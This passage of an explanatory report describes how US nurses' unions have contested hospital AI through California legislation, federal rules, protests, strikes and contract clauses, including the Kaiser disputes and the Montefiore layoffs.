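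| AB 2575 | Employers may not punish a worker solely for overriding clinical software; developers and hospitals may not escape liability because nobody overrode it | Vetoed |
| SB 903 | Limits on AI in mental health care, including a rule that a professional must interpret a questionnaire scored by AI | Vetoed |

The two signed laws take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1979 comes closest to the union's right to professional judgment, and it also extends California's medical confidentiality law to health chatbots. SB 503 gives hospitals, but not nurses, part of the right to transparency. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, developers will have to give their customers summaries of a system's training data, its evaluation and the risks of bias they know about. The firm expects hospitals to welcome this information, since developers have generally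 been unwilling to share it.

Early versions of AB 2575 would have given nurses their own access to such information. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet from May, promised clear rules for informing workers when AI is in use. At that time, the bill would have required hospitals to give written notice to everyone using a clinical system, including 90 days before a new one went live. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that amendments on 18 June reduced this to an inventory and a description of each system, available on request. The version that reached the governor, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), contains no disclosure requirement.

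Further amendments in August narrowed the bill to AI that aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, and AB 1979 uses the same definition. A hospital could plausibly argue that an acuity score used to plan the next shift does not aid any of these decisions. If that is right, neither bill addressed the union's most serious complaint or gave nurses the authority over staffing that Castillo had asked for.

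Hospitals, physicians and health insurers opposed AB 2575 throughout. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), an 18 August letter to the state Senate, their coalition argued that clinicians already have full oversight of these tools. It said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to set aside potentially life-saving data and expose a hospital to liability for correcting a clinician's mistake. It also objected to the cost of the disclosure rules, especially for hospitals that serve poor patients.

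The charge of unrestrained authority was exaggerated. The bill barred punishment "based solely on" an override and kept the duty to meet professional standards of care. The final text also kept the duty to follow an employer's written policies, except any policy that required staff to defer to the software.

But the coalition had identified a real difficulty. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient dies, the override and the poor care are the same act, and the hospital would struggle to show that it had disciplined the nurse for one and not the other.

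Newsom vetoed the bill over the same problem. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have handled retaliation complaints, would end up deciding clinical questions beyond that office's expertise. The legislature had tried to prevent this in the final text, which didn't require the commissioner to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, only on whether the employer had retaliated. But in a case like the sepsis one, it is hard to see how the commissioner could rule on retaliation without also ruling on the standard of care. The governor's objection is therefore reasonable, but it supports giving clinical disputes to someone better qualified and doesn't explain why nurses should go without the protection.

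It also has no bearing on the other half of the bill, which dealt with liability. In negligence law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. AB 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a nurse's failure to override bad advice was a superseding cause. They could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault, or that they themselves had taken reasonable precautions. Nonalgorithmic notes that Newsom's message did not discuss this provision.

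The loss of AB 2575 may matter more to nurses than the loss of the retaliation rule. Castillo warned in 2023 that employers use clinicians' freedom to override the software as a reason to blame them. AB 1979 now strengthens that freedom in law, and without AB 2575, a hospital sued over faulty software can still argue that the nurse had independent judgment and failed to use it.

The union's reaction was split. CNA president Sandy Reding called it "a historic day in California" because of the labour bills Newsom had signed. In a release the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, the national union said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. This goes too far, since the veto left existing protections in place and AB 1979 adds an obligation that a disciplined nurse could cite. But California nurses did not get the specific complaint procedure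 they had asked for. An override looks unlikely, since the Assembly approved the final text by 51 votes to 16, three short of the two-thirds an override would need.

SB 903 failed for a different reason. Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. He invited legislators to try again.

Nurses also gain from the new laws that cover workers in general. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), employers may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, which revives the core of SB 7. They must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, and they may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. Castillo had asked for far more. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that because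 her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. As the governor's office describes the law, Kaiser could keep scoring her but could not dismiss her on the score alone. Pillion still called the new laws "a big win for us".

None of these measures requires a regulator's approval before hospitals use a tool, patients' consent before AI is used in their treatment, or bargaining before an employer buys a tool.

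### Federal law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would normally handle approval before use. But under a 2016 law, much clinical decision support software doesn't count as a device. The exemption covers software that advises clinicians without analysing medical images or signals, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on applying this law, notably for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

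Federal law thus treats a clinician's ability to check the software as a reason not to require government review first. NNU wants both checks, and it complains that nurses often can't see how the software produced a score, which implies that many of them lack the ability the exemption relies on. The same 2016 law also exempts hospital administrative software, which probably includes most staffing tools, so even a stricter FDA would be unlikely to review the systems that nurses blame for understaffed shifts.

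State laws could fill some of these gaps, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so AB 1979 and SB 503 will apply unless Congress or a court sets them aside. The order still makes state legislation, the union's most productive route, less secure, and Congress has passed no comparable protections that nurses could rely on instead.

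## Protests, strikes and contract talks over AI

NNU has also taken its demands to employers. In Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, Cathy Kennedy argues that nurses need contracts giving them "a say in any kind of technology that came through the front doors". A contract covers only one employer and lasts a few years, but a union can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. The longest-running fight is at Kaiser.

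### The April 2024 protest

On 22 April 2024, CNA members from across California gathered outside Kaiser's San Francisco Medical Center with signs reading "Trust nurses, not AI", the same day Kaiser's international arm opened its Integrated Care Experience conference. In National Nurses United's *California Nurses Association demand patient safeguards against artificial intelligence technology* (2024), Michelle Gutierrez Vo called it "deeply troubling" that Kaiser was promoting itself as a leader in AI, in her view at its patients' expense. The union had announced that hundreds of nurses would attend. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) reported a crowd of about 200, less than 1% of the 24,000 nurses CNA then represented at Kaiser.

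Nurses at the rally wanted health care companies to pause new AI, show that it was tested and harmless, and review it with nurses before using it on patients. In its announcement, the union went further and demanded that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed".

Kaiser told KQED that it makes sure its AI tools are accurate and unbiased, that care teams remain at the centre of decisions, and that "AI does not replace human assessment". This addresses the fear of software making decisions alone, but not the complaint that managers side with a score against the nurse who has seen the patient, because a human makes that decision too. Robert Pearl, who used to run Kaiser's Northern California physician group, said he agreed with the nurses' concerns, though he was optimistic about what generative AI could do for patients.

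### Software that scored empathy

About 1,000 CNA members work in Kaiser's call centres, answering calls from patients who want advice or need to know how urgently they should be seen. Nurses told The Markup that in summer 2024 Kaiser began testing software that tried to judge empathy and tone from the voices of both nurses and patients. One nurse said it "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time".

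Nurses circulated a petition asking for patient privacy, more transparency, the right to use their professional judgment and a say in how Kaiser used the tool. The trial ended that November, although union representatives heard that managers might bring the software back. The union credits its pressure for ending the trial. That may be right, but Kaiser has not explained why the trial ended, and companies often stop tests for other reasons. Kaiser also declined to say whether patients knew that software was analysing their voices. It is unclear whether the empathy scores that Nicolle Pillion complained about in 2026 came from this trial or from a later system.

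The nurses' other main complaint is about call length. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticise calls longer than 15 minutes or summon nurses to evaluation meetings over them, and that call time counts towards a monthly performance score. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a union steward, once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal patient until the police arrived, knowing the call would hurt her average for weeks. She has accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers criticised only the length of a call, but she hasn't seen anyone dismissed for it. Another nurse, Pa Vue, lost points for repeating advice to a patient with a possible heart problem.

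Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance or enforce time limits. Both accounts could be partly true if managers raise long calls in meetings without formally scoring them, but the nurses say call time does affect their scores. The monthly evaluations would probably show whether it does.

Much of this dispute is about management practices that predate AI, such as timing calls. Kaiser drew criticism as early as 2002 for paying bonuses to non-nursing call-centre staff who kept calls short. Software adds closer monitoring. Nurses say one Kaiser system is designed to predict each day whether they are being unproductive or answering too slowly.

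Nobody has shown whether any of this harms patients. Advice nurses rarely learn what happens after a call, and when CalMatters, The Markup's parent organisation, asked the state's health plan regulator for complaints about Kaiser's call times in 2024, it found none. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because patients who got hurried advice would have no reason to know that the nurse was under time pressure. The effect on workers is better documented. In a 2023 survey of call centres in four countries, Virginia Doellgast and Sean O'Brady found that workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. The survey was not specific to nurses, but its findings fit what Kaiser's nurses describe. They used to get around ten minutes to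 finish their notes after a hard call and now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy.

CNA also says it stopped a pilot programme in which cameras would have replaced the nurses who sit beside confused patients. The public account includes no date, hospital or response from Kaiser. If the union's description is right, this was a more direct case of replacement than the empathy software, which graded nurses but still had them take the calls.

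### From rallies to a strike

By March 2025 NNU had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations over AI at hospitals nationwide, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Manila Bulletin. The broadest action came on 16 January 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses across US to rally over AI safeguards* reported plans for thousands of nurses to take part, with marches in Washington, Texas and California. The union combined AI with its older demand for safe staffing, so turnout isn't a measure of how much nurses cared about AI alone. Kaiser nurses picketed over AI again that autumn.

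On 18 March 2026, nurses at Kaiser stopped work for one day, their first stoppage there in a dispute over AI. The Markup described a strike "against AI", but KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*, which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, explains that CNA had called a sympathy strike in support of the National Union of Healthcare Workers. That union represents Kaiser's therapists and social workers and was striking over AI. Therapists feared that Kaiser would train AI models on transcripts of their sessions and use AI to take their jobs.

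Although AI was the issue, the nurses were not striking for terms of their own. CNA said beforehand that more than 23,000 of its members would take part, almost ten times the 2,400 mental health workers then negotiating a contract in Northern California. A strike that large gave Kaiser good reason to take AI seriously before its talks with the nurses began, but it is better evidence of solidarity than of how strongly nurses feel about hospital algorithms. Kaiser accused the unions of misrepresenting its plans and said many AI tools could give clinicians more time with patients.

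CNA's talks with Kaiser started in July 2026 and cover about 25,000 nurses at 22 facilities. Union representatives would not say beforehand what they intended to ask for on AI. On 1 September, nurses picketed Kaiser sites across California over short staffing and AI in patient care, as Vinasco (2026) reported in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*. The union called the Oakland protest an "informational picket", meaning a demonstration without a strike. KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (2026) put attendance there in the dozens. Twenter (2026) reported in *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* that the two sides were still negotiating on 9 September. As of early December, no deal or new strike appears to have been announced.

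### What contracts require

Contracts that mention AI differ mostly in when the employer must involve the union and whether the union can refuse. The table compares clauses that NNU affiliates have won to a 2025 agreement between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a group of other unions at Kaiser.

| Contract | When the duty applies | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| CNA and Kaiser, before the 2026 talks | When Kaiser introduces new technology | Notify the union |
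| Mission Hospital, North Carolina, 2024 | Before the hospital uses AI | Get the union's approval, by NNU's account |
| Montefiore, New York, 2026 | If AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care | Meet the union to avoid those effects |
| Alliance and Kaiser, 2025 | From choosing a problem to training staff | Involve workers and discuss plans in a joint task force |

Notice is the weakest of these rights, but a union needs it because it can't object to software it doesn't know about. CNA says Kaiser sometimes fails to give notice, so the union asks members to report any new technology and tries to keep its own count of the AI models in use. Kaiser refused to give The Markup a list.

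If NNU describes it accurately, Mission's clause is much stronger because it lets nurses refuse a tool before anyone depends on it. Hannah Drummond, the chief nurse representative there, told Healthcare Brew that the hospital had resisted the clause. The two sides settled during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital had no mains power for several days and staff kept their charts on paper. Drummond said relying on generative AI then would have been disastrous. This is a good argument for keeping up manual skills, but it applies as much to any electronic record as to AI.

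The New York clauses come from a January 2026 strike by about 15,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an NNU affiliate. In February, NYSNA announced agreements at Montefiore and the Mount Sinai hospitals that included safeguards on AI for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that NewYork-Presbyterian's tentative deal, reached later that month, also had AI safeguards.

The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, quoted what appears to be the NewYork-Presbyterian contract. It allows a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation to use clinical judgment, which is close to the right to override in NNU's bill of rights. The contract offers much less protection for jobs. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", managers and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts".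 The site objected that this guarantees discussions but not jobs, which is correct judging by the quoted wording. The word "directly" also lets the hospital argue that something else caused the losses.

Even a strong clause depends on enforcement, which can be slow. When a union believes an employer has broken a contract, it files a grievance, a formal complaint that may end with a decision by an outside arbitrator. In October 2026 an arbitrator resolved a dispute over Kaiser's underpayment of more than 1,000 nurses, which KQED dates back to at least 2021. Back pay can largely make up for a late decision about wages, but a new system is much harder to undo after several years, when the hospital has reorganised the work around it and the people who used to do that work have left.

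### Kaiser's agreement with other unions

The Alliance represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other health workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) calls the Alliance's agreement with Kaiser Permanente the first comprehensive one between a major American health care employer and its unions to involve workers in every stage of decisions about AI. Thomas Kochan, Erin Kelly and Arrow Minster analysed the negotiations in a report published by MIT Sloan (2026).

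The negotiators created a national task force, with five members from labour and five from management, to look at technology that affects several of Kaiser's regions. They decided against having one committee control every AI decision. Kaiser shares its plans for new systems with the task force, whose members hear from experts, guide training, raise concerns and recommend how to introduce the technology. Below the task force, thousands of existing teams of front-line staff identify problems that AI might solve. Kaiser is also upgrading its internal project tracker so that pilots are visible across the organisation.

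This gives workers information and influence much earlier than a notice clause does. A team that helps choose the problem can prevent a bad product instead of only objecting to it once it's finished. But the power to recommend is weaker than the power to withhold approval, and the labour members can't outvote management because the seats are split evenly.

According to the researchers, frontline staff became more open to AI when a union representative they knew personally had reassured them about it. Kaiser and the Alliance see this as a benefit of working together. A union that rejects labour-management partnerships, as NNU does, could see it as a warning that partnership would lead its officers to promote the employer's software.

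A seat on a committee does not guarantee that workers hear about new tools. Debru Carthan, who works in radiology at Kaiser, sits on an AI committee for the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which is separate from the Alliance. The coalition told The Markup that managers too often introduce AI without notice or input, and it runs a "see something, say something" campaign much like CNA's. It is too early to know whether the Alliance's agreement will work better.

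### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

Montefiore's clause faced its first test within months. The nurses involved worked in utilization review, where they read patients' charts and argue to insurers that the care is medically necessary. When they returned from the strike in February, they had to start using a product from Datavant, a health data company. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, told Prism, in an article republished by The Real News Network (2026), that they had expected to use it only to help clear the backlog from the strike. Once the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it.

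On 28 May, Montefiore wrote to 12 nurses that it would eliminate their posts in 45 days. The layoffs took effect on 12 July, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). The union NYSNA accused Montefiore of replacing the nurses with AI-powered software and breaking the new contract in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). Shuler had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). Shuler wanted a licensed nurse to keep the final review, with AI in a supporting role.

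Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". It told the Bronx Times that the product was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", but it did not tell Prism whether the program uses AI. Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, said managers had told staff that Datavant was not really AI and that "someone" would select the relevant records and send them to the insurer. She couldn't tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

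Hughes (2026) reports in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* that the clause applies if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines members' ability to care for patients, and that Montefiore must then meet the union to "avoid those impacts". NYSNA has filed a grievance, arguing that no such meeting took place. Executives reply that they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. The grievance was still under way in December 2026, and no arbitrator appears to have ruled on it.

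The hospital's argument is weak on fairness grounds. Montefiore chose the supplier and could ask how the product works. If not knowing were a defence, any employer could escape an AI clause by outsourcing the work. Datavant describes itself on its website as an AI platform. But the union has to show that AI caused the job losses. If clerks at Datavant now select the records by hand, Montefiore has simply outsourced 12 jobs, and a clause about AI may not help the union.

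Winning the grievance might not save the jobs either. The clause as quoted requires a meeting but does not require the hospital to keep anyone, although an arbitrator might order more. World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) concluded that the contract contained no meaningful protection against job losses from AI. That conclusion is too strong while the grievance is open, since a duty to meet before layoffs would at least have given the nurses time to propose alternatives. A clause that covered any automation or outsourcing, and barred layoffs until talks had finished, would have protected them much better.

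The effect on patients is uncertain. These nurses weren't treating anyone, as Montefiore says, but an insurer's refusal can delay treatment or leave a patient with the bill. Shuler said most of her cases were complex and didn't "fit a template". Comparing insurance denials before and after the change would show whether the software handles such cases worse.

### The protests against Palantir

NYSNA also objected to Datavant's two partnerships with Palantir, a data analysis company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Nurses feared that patients' immigration status could reach ICE. The Bronx Times could not confirm a direct connection between the companies, and Montefiore said its program had nothing to do with Palantir.

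The national union was by then campaigning against Palantir itself. National Nurses United reported in *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'* (2026) that hundreds of nurses and supporters blocked traffic in eight cities on 27 August 2026, including Palo Alto, Chicago, Washington and Asheville. They demanded that hospitals and elected officials cut all ties with the company. In *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation*, Harrison (2026) reported the nurses' objections on both issues for People's World, a left-wing labour paper.

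In its invitation, *Join union nurses' Palantir Out Day of Action in Chicago*, National Nurses United opens with political objections to Palantir, which it accuses of fuelling killings by ICE, mass deportation, illegal American wars and genocide in Gaza. The union mentions hospitals only at the end, where it says Palantir and health care companies profit by "automating unsafe staffing". This is essentially the union's complaint about acuity software, applied to a new supplier. The invitation contains no evidence that Palantir's products leave wards short of nurses. Nurses have told Healthcare Brew that scheduling tools put them on the wrong shifts, but the report doesn't link those errors to Palantir.

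Privacy falls partly under both sets of objections. Patients who think a hospital's software supplier might pass their details to ICE may stay away when they are ill, whether or not the fear is justified. The hospital could reduce that risk by publishing what data the supplier receives and what it may do with them. It could also address the staffing complaint in contract talks by changing how it schedules nurses. Neither step would satisfy nurses who object to Palantir's work for ICE and the military, because they want the hospital to stop doing business with the company.
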